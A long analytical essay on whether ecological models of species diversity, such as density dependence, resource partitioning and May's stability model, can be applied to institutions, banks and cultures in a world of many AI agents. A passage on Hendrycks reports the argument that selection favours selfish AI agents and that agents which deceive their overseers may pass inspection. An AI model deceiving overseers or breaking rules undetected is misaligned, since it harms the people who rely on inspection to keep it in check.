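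Forethought therefore proposes delaying large-scale space settlement and the use of resources from space, and requiring international agreement for claims outside the solar system. It also suggests that new laws and institutions should expire after, say, 20 years or a set amount of computation unless people renew them. Its example is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later.

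If settlements around different stars had to renew a law jointly every 20 years, a settlement more than ten light years from the proposer could not receive the proposal and return its vote in time. Unless its people had voted in advance, the law would either lapse there or continue without their consent. If the law were written to lapse, the time limit would in practice return power to each settlement.

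All of this depends on rules that hardly anyone is negotiating yet. According to Forethought, the people who could agree on them mostly think very rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years is extremely unlikely. If they are wrong, the first group to reach resources in space may set the rules alone.

### What a budget can show

For a given power supply and efficiency, the budget limits how many agents can run at once. It does not limit the number of institutions, because part-time agents can share hardware and people can still run institutions without AI. Nor does it determine how many kinds of institution there will be. Fourteen million agents could use the same amount of electricity whether each worked for a different kind of institution or all worked for the same kind.

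## How far are institutions like species?

Places with more energy usually have more species. If institutions are like species, a world with more energy and more agents should have more kinds of institutions. This prediction is reliable only to the extent that kinds of institutions appear and disappear for the same reasons that species do.

The comparison is worth taking seriously because it has already produced useful research. Since Hannan and Freeman's 1977 article, sociologists have applied models from population biology to newspapers, trade unions, breweries and many other organisations. Two ideas from this research, density dependence and resource partitioning, matter most here.

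### Density dependence

Organisational ecologists often record every founding and failure in an industry over decades or centuries. They have repeatedly found that organisations of the same form help one another at first and hinder one another later.

Brewpubs, which are bars or restaurants that brew their own beer, illustrate why. The owner of a city's first brewpub has to convince a bank, a licensing officer and the public that such a place makes sense, but by the fiftieth everybody has seen one. Organisational ecologists call this acceptance "legitimacy". But brewpubs also compete for drinkers and staff, so the fiftieth takes customers from the other 49 while adding almost nothing to the form's legitimacy. As the number of organisations grows, foundings therefore tend to rise and then fall, while the failure rate tends to fall and then rise. This pattern is called density dependence, where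 "density" means the number of organisations of one form.

A typical formula for the number of foundings per year is

foundings = k × N^α × e^(−γN²)

where N is the number of existing organisations and k is a constant. The term N^α, with α between 0 and 1, represents legitimacy, which grows more and more slowly. The last term represents competition, which hardly matters at first and then grows quickly. Foundings peak at N = √(α/2γ). With the invented values k = 1, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.000001, the peak is at 500 organisations:

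| Existing organisations | Foundings per year |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10 |
| 500 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 12 |
| 1,500 | 4 |

The number of American craft brewers followed this pattern for a while. Elzinga, Tremblay and Tremblay (2015), in *Craft Beer in the United States*, counted 2 in 1979, 269 in 1990 and 1,625 in 1998. The number then stayed between about 1,450 and 1,700 for nine years before growing again, to 2,347 by 2012. The Brewers Association's *Annual Report Includes Release of 2025 Production Data* (2026) gives 9,578 craft breweries for 2025. Beervana's *The Final Numbers for Craft Beer in 2025 Are … Not Great* warns that this figure is almost certainly too high, but even half of it would be far above the roughly 1,600 that an ecologist in 2007 might reasonably have taken as the most the country could support.

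The market may be crowded again. According to the Brewers Association, 300 craft breweries opened in 2025, down from 518 the year before, and 481 closed, down from 591. Density dependence predicts fewer openings in a crowded market, but it also predicts a higher failure rate, and closures fell. Americans also bought 5.7% less beer that year, which would discourage founders however crowded the market was.

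The sociologist Lynne Zucker objected in 1989 that density is not a direct measure of legitimacy. Growth in the number of brewpubs might make them more acceptable, or a change in public taste might cause both, and the formula would fit either case.

Density dependence also describes one form at a time, so it does not predict how many forms there will be. If anything, it suggests that cheap AI labour would help established forms more than new ones. The founder of a new kind of court, for example, would still have to explain it to everybody, even if it cost little to run.

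### Large brewers and small ones

Resource partitioning concerns the mix of forms. The sociologist Glenn Carroll proposed it in the 1980s to explain why small, specialised newspapers could do well in cities where a few large papers dominated.

Suppose a region has 100,000 beer drinkers and ten medium-sized breweries, each aiming at a slightly different taste. Larger breweries have lower costs, so the ten merge or fail until only two are left. Both brew for the 80,000 people in the middle of the market. The other 20,000 can now buy only beer they don't much like, and could support 20 small breweries with 1,000 customers each. Concentration among the large breweries has made room for the small ones. This could not happen in Salop's model, because users are spread evenly around a circle with no middle.

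Carroll and Swaminathan (2000), in *Why the microbrewery movement?*, tested the idea on American brewing, where a few mass producers were gaining ground while small specialists multiplied. They found strong support for it and concluded that the two trends were "fundamentally interrelated". Stanford Graduate School of Business (2002) reports that Carroll saw the same pattern in airlines, auditing, music recording and newspapers.

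The figures from Elzinga and colleagues show both trends. "Macro" brewers are the mass producers.

| | 1979 | 1996 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro brewers | 42 | 28 | 19 |
| Craft brewers | 2 | 1,277 | 2,347 |
| Macro brewers' market share | 97.4% | 91.0% | 80.3% |
| Craft brewers' market share | 0.0% | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| Imports' market share | 2.6% | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The Treasury Department's *Competition in the Markets for Beer, Wine, and Spirits* (2022) reports that the United States had 89 breweries at its low point in the late 1970s and 6,406 in 2020. But it also reports that Anheuser-Busch InBev had about 42.4% of the market by revenue in 2021 and Molson Coors about 22.4%. Those two shares alone put the effective number of brewers at order 2 below 4.4, however the other brewers divided the rest. Nearly three-quarters of the breweries made 1,000 barrels or less each in 2020, and together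 they produced about 0.6% of the beer.

The number of breweries has risen enormously, but the number of kinds of brewery has risen only slightly. The Brewers Association sorts its 9,578 craft breweries into four types: taprooms, brewpubs, microbreweries and regional breweries. If each brewery counts equally, the effective number of types at order 2 is about 3. Measured by market share, the effective number of groups in the table (macro, craft and imports) rose from 1.05 in 1979 to 1.5 in 2012, so drinkers became somewhat more evenly spread among them.

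Besides concentration, changes in federal law helped craft brewing grow. In 1978 Congress cut the tax on small brewers' first 60,000 barrels from $9 to $7 a barrel and decriminalised home brewing, through which several founders learned their trade. Elzinga and colleagues know of no other American industry in which home production led to so many new businesses. The timing also fits resource partitioning imperfectly, because the two largest brewers both lost market share between 2003 and 2013 while the number of craft brewers grew. The theory can accommodate this, since it requires only that the centre of the market is already concentrated, but it then explains less about when the growth happened.

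Small brewers also benefit from customers who care who made their beer. UC Davis' *Research Offers Caution for Craft Breweries* reports Swaminathan's view that an authentic identity with local consumers is one of the keys to success. Large brewers have tried to get around this preference. Coors sells Blue Moon, for example, and Elzinga and colleagues found nothing on its label connecting it to a large brewer.

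Resource partitioning leaves room for small specialists because a large organisation cannot cheaply serve minority tastes. A brewery built to make millions of barrels of one lager is bad at making forty different beers. But a national court staffed by AI agents might easily offer forty different procedures. If it did, small courts would survive mainly where people cared who ran them. The fishmongers, for example, might insist on an arbitrator who answers to them.

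### How to test an argument by analogy

In the research on breweries, sociologists borrowed models from biology and tested them on organisations, so their findings do not really depend on analogy. The argument from energy to institutions still relies on analogy, because nobody has observed a society with billions of AI agents.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates arguments from analogy with one from 1785. The philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it reasonable to suppose that they might also have living creatures. In the economist John Maynard Keynes's terms, the known similarities are the positive analogy and the known differences are the negative analogy. Life, in Reid's argument, is part of the neutral analogy, which consists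 of features of the Earth that other planets may or may not share.

Counting similarities and differences is a poor way to judge such an argument, because some similarities weaken it. Researchers have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that there could be simple life on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. Yet life was more likely on the warmer, ancient Mars, because cold makes life harder.

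The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore set out analogies in two columns, one for each system, with similar features side by side and causally related features in the same column. In her view, a good scientific analogy needs a causal connection between the shared features and the predicted one, and the systems must not differ in anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once learned a lot by treating heat as a fluid. But the total quantity of a fluid stays the same as it flows, and Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable once physicists discovered that this isn't true of heat.

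Which differences are essential depends on the conclusion. A rectangle and a box differ in many ways, but a square has the largest area of any rectangle with the same perimeter, and this correctly suggests that a cube has the largest volume of any box with the same surface area. Paul Bartha's more recent account starts from this problem. He asks for a clear explanation of why the feature occurs in the familiar system, and then asks whether any known difference would prevent the same explanation from working in the other. Only a difference that would do so is critical, and the rest can be ignored, however striking they are.

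The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, and thinks that each depends on particular facts. Bartha's questions still help to identify which facts to look for. Many analogies aim only to show that an idea is worth investigating, which is a much lower standard than showing that it is probably true.

### From more energy to more institutions

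The simplest biological explanation is that more energy supports larger populations, which die out less often, so species accumulate until extinctions occur as often as new species form. The fertilised meadows show that this explanation is incomplete even for plants and animals. AI also uses energy directly but might add to the supply only indirectly, by helping people build power stations faster.

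Institutions still resemble species in that they need resources and small ones often fail. New Albion, one of the first new craft breweries, opened in California in 1976 and closed in 1982, apparently because it was too small to make a profit.

We can use the earlier model of species to test the differences between species and institutions one at a time. In that model, the number of species settles at S = vJ/a, where J is the number of individuals, v is the rate at which each species gives rise to new ones, and aS/J is each species' yearly chance of dying out. For institutions, J is the number of users and S is the number of forms. If a/v = 10,000, a million users support 100 forms. A difference is critical if it stops S from depending on J.

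**Copying from unrelated institutions.** Institutions copy from unrelated institutions all the time. The founder of the New Albion brewery sold beer as a drink to have with food, an approach he took from the wineries around him in Sonoma. Bacteria also exchange genes with distant relatives, but an oak cannot acquire a useful gene from a salmon. New species usually form when a barrier keeps populations apart. Such a barrier does not stop the founder of an institution from reading about a foreign court, so places that would otherwise develop different institutions may adopt the same ones.

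Copying can also create new forms by combining parts of old ones. If every pair of forms produces new combinations at a yearly rate w, about wS²/2 new forms appear each year. Losses are still aS²/J. Gains and losses now both grow with the square of S, so they cannot balance at any particular number of forms. If J is greater than 2a/w, the number of forms grows without limit, and if J is smaller, it shrinks. In practice, most combinations would be useless and something else would stop the growth. But this difference from species is still critical because it removes the steady relation between energy and diversity.

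**Merging and revival.** Species sometimes merge through interbreeding, but institutions merge much more often. When Miller and Coors combined their American businesses, no form disappeared, because both were already mass producers. But two forms became one in the 1870s, when England merged its courts of common law with its courts of equity, which had followed different rules for centuries. If each form has a yearly chance g of merging into another, the number of forms settles at (v − g)J/a. Ten times the users still means ten times the forms, as long as new forms appear faster than old ones merge. Otherwise, the number of forms falls, however much energy is available. Merging is therefore critical only if AI makes it very easy to combine institutions.

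Revival works in the opposite direction. Unlike the dodo, an institutional form that has disappeared can be brought back. By 1965 the Anchor brewery in San Francisco had one employee and was about to close. Fritz Maytag bought it, saved its unusual steam beer and later revived traditional porter. If people revive nine in ten of the forms that disappear, the model gives 1,000 forms for a million users instead of 100. That is a large effect, but the number of forms is still proportional to the number of users, so the argument still holds.

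Unlike a finch, which belongs to one species, a person can belong to a church, a trade union and a tennis club at the same time. If each of a million people uses ten institutions, there are ten million memberships to share out, and the model gives 1,000 forms with no additional people or energy. The limit on the number of forms is then how many institutions each person has time for. AI agents could raise that limit by going to meetings and reading the minutes, but only if members were happy to leave these tasks to them.

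People can join several clubs or associations at once. This is critical, because the number of people then no longer limits how many of these groups can exist. Criminal courts are more like species, since a defendant normally cannot choose a different court for each charge.

**Legal bans and requirements.** From 1920 to 1933 the United States banned nearly all commercial production of alcoholic drinks. Today many states require a particular institutional form by making producers sell through separate distributors. Distilleries have the resources to ship bottles to people's homes, but the law often prevents it. The Treasury Department reported in 2022 that 47 states let wineries ship to consumers, while only nine states and Washington, DC, let distilleries do so.

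One defense of the analogy is that law acts like climate. On the coldest islands, extra area hardly increases the number of bird species, and a strict law could likewise hold down the number of institutions without disproving that resources matter elsewhere. A critical difference is that institutions can influence the laws that limit them. Some retailers and wholesalers, for example, opposed looser shipping laws because direct sales would compete with them. An institution that gains resources from AI could use them to have its rivals banned, whereas a species can't use extra energy to change the climate against its competitors.

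**Who draws the boundaries.** In 2014 the Brewers Association changed its definition of a craft brewer to allow more use of corn and rice. Yuengling, an old and large Pennsylvania company, then qualified, and it now tops the association's ranking. A brewery can also lose the title when a larger drinks company buys a quarter of it, even if the beer stays the same. Choices' *The Craft Beer Revolution* notes that no definition is generally accepted across countries.

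Biologists also argue over where one species ends and another begins, but whether two populations of finches can interbreed does not depend on what any organization decides. This difference is not critical, because it does not affect what causes institutions to appear or vanish. But it does make it easy to appear to confirm the prediction by dividing old categories more finely, so anyone testing the prediction should fix the categories beforehand.

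The argument therefore gives little reason to expect a particular number of institutional forms, or even to be confident that the number would rise with energy. It can still justify looking for that link in specific cases. The best candidates would be institutions that people use one at a time, that the law leaves alone and that rarely copy from one another, though there may not be many of these.

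### Penrose's objection

The most famous difference between institutions and species is that people design institutions. In 1952 the economist Edith Penrose made this a central argument against biological analogies in the theory of the firm.

She criticized the idea that firms have a life cycle. An animal ages because of how its body works, but she saw no comparable law that makes a firm grow old. She also criticized an argument Armen Alchian had published two years earlier. Alchian observed that even if managers acted almost at random, the firms that happened to make profits would survive, so an economist could explain which firms exist without knowing what their managers intended.

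Penrose replied that this leaves out why firms compete. Animals compete because they have more young than the available food can support. Firms do not breed, so new competitors appear only because somebody wants to make money. Describing a new product as a chance mutation also misses the easiest explanation, which is that its inventor was trying to solve a problem. And a firm that does badly in its environment may be able to change it, for instance by lobbying for a different law.

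Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on the biology, which he had used only to help explain it. This defence of his theory seems fair, but in making it he conceded much of Penrose's point about analogies.

Penrose also had political reasons to distrust biological analogies. Levallois (2011), in *Why Were Biological Analogies in Economics "A Bad Thing"?*, found that she thought they could carry a conservative bias, as in social Darwinism, which presented the success of the powerful as natural. He connects her view with her experiences, including her defence of the scholar Owen Lattimore during the McCarthy era. Such motives do not make her arguments any better or worse.

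Foresight weakens the argument from energy less than Penrose's objection might suggest. A founder who plans carefully still can't run a court without money or users, so resources limit which institutions can survive. Plans are also unreliable. Jim Koch's family, who had a history in brewing, urged him not to go into the business, but his Boston Beer Company made him a billionaire. Several founders learned from New Albion and then succeeded where it had failed, which looks much like trial and error.

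Foresight changes how extra resources are used. A bird population cannot decide to remain one species, but the people who run a successful institution can decide to spend everything on expanding it. They can also keep it from splitting into new forms, for example by requiring every branch to use the same rulebook. Extra resources then lead to more kinds of institution only if enough people want them.

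### Selection without biology

The economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen gave a more ambitious reply to objections like Penrose's. Their position, generalised Darwinism, is that societies literally evolve by selection. Institutions, like organisms, vary, pass on some of their features and survive or spread at different rates. Selection operates wherever these conditions hold, whether the features pass through genes, habits or written rules. On this view, foresight is one source of variation. Planners also have to choose among possible plans, and their preferences have causes that need explaining.

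Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points to the Price equation to show how general the idea is. The equation describes how the average value z̄ of any trait changes:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here w is how much each member of the population grows or spreads, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term measures selection, or how much faster members with more of the trait spread. The second measures how much the members themselves change.

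Suppose 20 of 100 equally busy courts hold hearings by video. Over the next year, these 20 courts' caseloads double while the other caseloads stay the same, so selection alone raises the share of cases heard by video from 20% to 33%. If a quarter of the other courts also switch to video, the share reaches 50%. Selection accounts for about 13 percentage points of the increase and deliberate redesign for about 17.

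The equation is correct for any figures, so its second term can include everything Penrose cared about, but the equation cannot predict how large that term will be. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that the general principles are not enough and that researchers must add the details of each case. Those details include the copying, merging and lawmaking that complicate the argument from energy.

Selection also does not generally increase the number of kinds. If the video courts kept doubling their caseload every year and the other courts' caseloads stayed the same, they would hear 99.6% of cases after ten years. The effective number of kinds at order 2 would rise from about 1.5 to 2 after two years and then fall almost to 1. Selection preserves variety only if rare kinds have some advantage, as small specialists do under resource partitioning, or if new kinds appear fast enough to replace those that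 lose.

Hendrycks argues that AI agents themselves are likely to meet all three conditions for selection. Agents differ in their goals and abilities. Developers base new agents on old ones, and agents may imitate one another, so features persist even though agents do not reproduce. Companies will use some agents far more than others. Because developers can replace agents quickly, millions of generations could pass within a human lifetime.

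He argues that competition would favour selfish agents, meaning those that spread at other people's expense, whether or not they intend to. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so a company that uses the first kind may beat its rivals.

This conclusion needs more than the three conditions. Dog breeders also select among animals that vary and inherit traits, and they have mostly produced dogs that are friendly to people. Which traits spread depends on who selects and what they reward. If customers, courts and insurers reliably punished companies for harmful agents, selection could favour harmless ones. Hendrycks recognises that worldwide coordination could prevent the competition he fears, and his remedies include regulation and institutions that encourage cooperation. But he doubts that people will control the process for long,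 because agents that deceive their overseers may be the ones that pass inspection.

Selection among agents could increase or reduce their variety. Hendrycks expects many different agents, because armies, companies and private users want different things and because a varied population copes better with change. But his example of web browsers shows that competition can also make rivals more alike. Google's Chrome was so successful that Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and built its replacement on the same underlying technology as Chrome. People could still choose between the two companies' browsers, but the browsers had more in common than before.

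## What happened when ecological reasoning was applied to society?

Writers have used ecological reasoning to recommend rules for banks, to defend social diversity against digital control, and to warn that the world has too few cultures. Researchers have since checked parts of the banking argument against financial records. The other two arguments have much less evidence.

### How one bank's failure could spread

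Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, regulators mostly asked whether each bank was safe on its own. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May argued that regulators should also ask how trouble spreads between banks. Haldane and May borrowed this approach from research on food webs and infectious diseases.

In their model, a bank owns loans to other banks and "external assets", such as mortgages. It owes money to depositors and to other banks. Its capital is what would be left if it paid all its debts. In the simplest version, all banks are the same size, and each owes money to z other banks. Loans to other banks make up a share θ of a bank's assets, and its capital equals a share γ of its assets.

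Suppose a shock destroys a fraction f of one bank's external assets. The bank fails if

f(1 − θ) > γ

The rest of the loss falls on its creditor banks. As long as the failed bank owed them at least that much, each of them also fails if

(f(1 − θ) − γ)/z > γ

For example, suppose a bank has 20% of its assets in loans to other banks and loses a quarter of the rest, or 20% of its total assets. The table shows what happens to its creditors.

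| Capital of every bank | Creditor banks | Loss to each creditor | Do the creditors fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3 | 5.3% | Yes |
| 4% | 5 | 3.2% | No |
| 6% | 3 | 4.7% | No |
| 3% | 5 | 3.4% | Yes |

When a failed bank has more creditors, each loses less, which can prevent further failures. But if the losses are still too large for them to absorb, more banks fail at once.

Losses of this kind shrink as they spread, and Haldane and May thought other kinds were more dangerous. A failing bank may sell its assets quickly, which lowers their price and hurts every bank that holds similar ones. Banks may also call in their loans as a precaution, which forces their borrowers to do the same. Neither process weakens as more banks become involved.

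Haldane and May also warned that banks can make themselves safer in a way that makes the whole system more fragile. Suppose there are N banks and N kinds of asset. Each asset has a small, independent chance ε of losing so much value that it would ruin a bank that held nothing else. If each bank holds a different asset, all of them fail together with probability ε^N. If every bank holds an equal share of every asset, they either all survive or all fail, and the probability of failure is N^N × ε^N/N!. With five banks and a 1% chance for each asset, the results are:

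| | Chance that a particular bank fails | Chance that all five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different asset | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Every bank holds the same mixture | 1 in 384 million | 1 in 384 million |

Holding the same mixture of assets makes total collapse 26 times as likely, but it almost eliminates individual failures. On these figures, identical banks would be the worse arrangement only if total collapse were more than about 20 million times as bad as one bank's failure. The example alone is therefore a weak argument for diversity. The argument is stronger when banks sell in a hurry, because a bank that sells assets the others also hold damages all of them.

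*Institutional Diversity and Bank Stability* (2020) extends this reasoning from assets to types of institution. If a country has only one type of bank, a weakness in that type's business model threatens every bank at once.

Haldane and May recommended that all banks hold more capital and more easily sold assets. The largest and best-connected banks would hold the most, because they resemble the "super-spreaders" who infect unusually many people in an epidemic. Regulators would also encourage banks to differ in their business models and ways of managing risk, and consider separating risky trading from ordinary banking so that losses in one could not easily reach the other.

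### Johnson's objection and the later tests

The physicist Neil Johnson replied in the same issue of *Nature* with *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*. He compared Haldane and May's approach to a paper plane, which can help explain flight but would be a poor design for an airliner. A tiny change in such a model's assumptions can turn a stable system into an unstable one. Traders can also change their connections almost instantly, which standard food-web models do not allow for. Johnson wanted each model to undergo rigorous statistical tests against financial data and carry a quantified warning about its limits before anyone based policy on it.

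His main example was a separate model that Haldane and May had taken from other researchers. It concerns derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. When there are few kinds of derivative, trading is steady, but beyond a certain number, a small change in the reward banks require for taking risks can greatly change how much they trade. Johnson pointed out that the model's creators had said its parameters would be hard to estimate for real markets.

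In a piece published alongside Johnson's reply, the economist Thomas Lux defended Haldane and May. He argued that similar patterns of connection can lead to similar behaviour in very different systems, and that existing research on banks had barely addressed this. But Lux also called for data on how banks were connected. He and Johnson disagreed mainly about whether the analogy should influence regulators before those data were available.

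Johnson's standard is reasonable for a detailed rule, such as a limit on the number of banks that may lend to one another, but it is probably too strict for a rule that helps under many assumptions, such as requiring more capital, which protects a bank whatever caused its loss. Regulators also could not suspend all rules while they waited for tests, and the existing rules relied on models that had just performed badly.

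Haldane and May restated their case a month later in a *Financial Times* article, *The birds and the bees, and the big banks* (2011), without mentioning Johnson or offering a statistical test. They argued that large banks needed extra capital because of the damage their failure would cause, even if large banks were no more likely to fail than small ones. Lehman Brothers, for example, had more than a million relationships with trading partners when it collapsed. In 2016 both men signed a letter to *Science* by Battiston, Farmer and colleagues, defending models of this general kind. One criticism was that the models left out fraud, and the signatories replied that researchers could add agents that cheat.

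Some of the tests Johnson wanted came later. In *The decline of solvency contagion risk* (2017), Bardoscia, Barucca and colleagues used records of what British banks owed one another from 2008 to 2015. Their model includes losses even before a bank fails, because creditors reduce the value of the bank's debts as soon as repayment looks less certain. They found that the risk from this channel fell to a negligible level, almost entirely because banks held more capital and lent less to one another.

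Bardoscia and colleagues found that changes in how capital was distributed among the banks made contagion losses worse in 2009–2010 and 2011–2012, even though the banks' total capital was rising or roughly steady. This supports Haldane and May's claim that regulators need to look at the whole system. The Bank of England now uses the model in its annual stress test, which examines whether banks could survive a severe shock.

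Other research narrows the claim. Young and Glasserman (2014), in *How likely is contagion in financial networks?*, found that losses passed directly between banks matter most when banks differ greatly in size and the first to fail has borrowed heavily, with much of the debt owed to other financial institutions. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson (2021), in *Solvency distress contagion risk*, found that contagion risk first rises and then falls as networks become more connected. In British data, they found that the shape of the network mattered less because the large, well-connected banks held extra capital.

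These studies use real debts and balance sheets, but they mostly calculate what would happen in a hypothetical crisis and do not show that the models can predict which banks will fail. They also concentrate on losses from unpaid debts, which Haldane and May considered less dangerous than hurried sales and hoarding. Covi and Škrinjarić, in *Beyond the sum of its parts*, have since combined losses and cash shortages in one model of British banks, using data from 2015 to 2024.

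Some statistical evidence also supports diversity among banks. *Banking Stability* measured how American banking groups differed in their business, assets and funding from 2000 to 2021, and found that the more unusual groups contributed less to the risk of a general crisis. This is a correlation, and unusual banks may be safer for other reasons. *Heterogeneity of business models and banking sector resilience* studied 1,268 banks in 33 countries and found that banks with more varied sources of revenue tended to become more alike, as Haldane and May had warned.

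Regulators now require extra capital from banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. Haldane and May cannot take all the credit, because their article describes an international body, the Financial Stability Board, as already leading work on such rules. The analogy seems to have been most useful as a source of questions. Soon after the exchange, Collins (2011) similarly noted in *Banking as an ecosystem* that biologists' tools can be valuable even where the biology does not apply. The later models of British banks do not depend on findings about food webs.

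### Does diversity make a society stable?

Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich applied ecological reasoning to society as a whole. In *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (2015), he warned that governments or companies might use AI and personal data to find a supposedly best way of running society, then manipulate or punish people until they followed it. Minorities would come under pressure, and many people would end up behaving alike. Helbing called this a "diversity collapse".

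He argued that a society is more like an ecosystem than a machine, so losing social diversity is like losing species. At worst, the whole system could collapse, and he claimed that this is why totalitarian regimes often end in war. He wanted people to protect social diversity much as they protect biodiversity. He proposed making different systems work together rather than imposing common standards on them, with personal digital assistants helping people benefit from their differences.

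Helbing supported the claim about collapse and war with a draft of his own book, rather than testing it against the history of different regimes. Ecologists have also disagreed for decades about whether diversity makes ecosystems stable, so the ecological half of the comparison is less secure than he suggested.

In the 1950s and 1960s, many ecologists thought it did. If a fox can eat rabbits, voles and birds, a bad year for rabbits need not starve it. In 1972 May tested this intuition with a mathematical model. He imagined S species, each of which would return to its usual numbers after a small disturbance if it lived alone. He then let a random share C of the pairs affect each other, with interactions that were equally likely to be positive or negative and had a typical strength σ. A large community of this kind is almost certain to recover from small disturbances if

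σ√(SC) < 1

where the species' own tendency to recover has a strength of 1. Each species is affected by about SC others. Because some of these effects are positive and others negative, they partly cancel, and their combined strength grows with the square root of SC. Once it exceeds 1, a disturbance grows instead of fading.

The table shows how strong the interactions can be when a tenth of all pairs interact.

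| Species S | Interactions per species SC | Largest stable σ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 400 | 40 | 0.16 |
| 1,600 | 160 | 0.08 |

Going from 100 to 400 species therefore halves the interaction strength that the community can tolerate. But if C also falls from 0.1 to 0.025, each species still interacts with about ten others, and the limit stays at 0.32. In this model, having many species is dangerous only if they also have many or strong links.

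*Are large complex economic systems unstable?* (2010) describes two objections to May's analysis, that it considered only small disturbances around a steady state and that real species are not connected at random. It counters that later models with cycles, chaos and more realistic networks also became less stable as they grew more complex.

Real ecosystems do not follow this pattern. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues, 2016) analysed 116 food webs from around the world and found no relationship between complexity and stability. It attributed this partly to the large number of weak interactions in real food webs. As Haldane and May noted, existing ecosystems have also survived a long process of selection, whereas the ones May modelled were random. Someone who founds thousands of new institutions in a few years may create a system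 closer to May's random ones.

"Stability" can also mean different things. May asked whether every species would return to its earlier numbers, but a farmer may care only whether a meadow produces about as much hay each year. Suppose the yearly growth of each plant species varies by 50% around its average, independently of the others. With one species, total growth varies by 50%. With 25 equally common species, it varies by only 10%, because some species' good years partly offset others' bad years. In the 1990s, David Tilman's experiments on grassland in Minnesota found that total growth was steadier in more diverse plots, although the growth of individual species was not.

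A society might similarly have working courts every year even as particular kinds of court appeared and disappeared. Helbing's argument is more plausible for this kind of stability, if the different courts do not all fail for the same reason.

Haldane and May's own article shows how easily the two meanings are confused. They wrote that complex ecosystems such as rainforests tend to be more fragile than simple ones such as savannahs, and that banking needed more diversity. Yet rainforests are far more diverse than savannahs. Their advice is consistent only if banks become more different without becoming more numerous or more closely connected. Helbing's proposal to help varied systems work together would give each of them more links. This could be dangerous if May's model applies, but data from real food webs give little reason to rely on that model.

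### Are there too few cultures?

Robin Hanson uses biology to argue that variety helps societies improve. A feature that all members of a species share, such as how they reproduce, is hard to change in one member at a time. He thinks such features improve mainly when some species survive and others die out. Likewise, it is hard for people to live by different norms from everybody around them, although they can easily try a new song or tool. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that norms and ideas about status therefore improve mainly through selection among whole cultures.

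Suppose only one in 20 changes to a norm helps a culture in the long run. If 100 cultures each try a different change, the chance that at least one improves is more than 99%, and the others can copy it or lose ground to it. A single world culture that tries one change has a 5% chance of improving and no other culture to compare itself with.

Hanson thinks the world has moved towards the second situation. Cultures are fewer and more alike than they were centuries ago, famine and war eliminate them less often, and their norms change faster. He calls the result cultural drift and sees falling birth rates as one consequence. If the population shrinks, he expects the world to make a little more than half a century's worth of progress, measured at past rates, before innovation stops. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a discussion of a talk he gave in 2024, reports his example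 of the Amish and Mennonites, whose numbers he says double every 20 years. At that rate, their population would grow about a thousandfold in two centuries.

In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson suggests that AI could help with this drift if people let AI systems compete under capitalism. He expects that owners could copy the systems faster than the economy grows, so the systems' wages would fall until they barely covered the systems' costs. Badly adapted AI cultures would then fail quickly. He thinks people might prevent this if they like AI systems enough to protect them from competition, or fear them enough to tie them to human values by law.

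Competition would increase selection among cultures, but it might not restore variety. Hanson expects easy communication to push AI systems towards a single culture. He also thinks different groups might manage the change from human to AI workers in different ways, which would add some variety. If competition eliminated cultures faster than new ones formed, the original problem would eventually return, because selection needs several cultures to act on.

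Several objections concern what Hanson means by a better adapted culture. One question in the discussion of his talk was why it would be a problem if the Amish replaced modern liberal culture, since that would be normal selection. Hanson replied that people value things about their own culture that would be lost, just as Romans who loved theirs should have wanted to prevent its fall. This is a good reason for them to worry, but it only supports preserving their own culture, not having many cultures in general.

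A commenter on Hanson's post about capitalism objects that he uses "adaptive" in several senses. A culture may spread because its members have many children or because other people copy it. An AI system may spread because it earns money for its owner. Companies can profit from practices that leave their workers little time for children, so a practice can be adaptive in one sense and maladaptive in another. An AI culture that was very good at making money might have no role for people.

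Here too, cultures differ critically from species because they can copy each other. A culture with a harmful norm can adopt a better one without dying out. People can also move to countries whose norms suit them. Hanson could answer that copying makes cultures more alike, and that people copy what is prestigious even when it does them no good. But he would need evidence that norms have become worse at serving some stated purpose. Falling birth rates are not enough, since contraception, education or housing costs could also explain them.

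### Arguments for diversity that need no biology

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) takes a different approach to diversity, examining how many people with power over the long-term future would produce the best outcome. Suppose a few of them are "bodhisattvas", who want to use most of their resources to do good and are right about what is good. A few "rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. The rest are "easygoers", who care little about distant galaxies. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value.

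With very few powerholders, there will probably be no bodhisattva among them. Adding powerholders raises the expected share until the group is likely to include at least one bodhisattva or rival, after which the share hardly changes. The model can also include "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce the value to zero. The table assumes that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The last column adds one destroyer per 100,000 people, which is within Forethought's range.

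| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | Almost 0% |

Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could destroy so much, so it gives the last column less weight.

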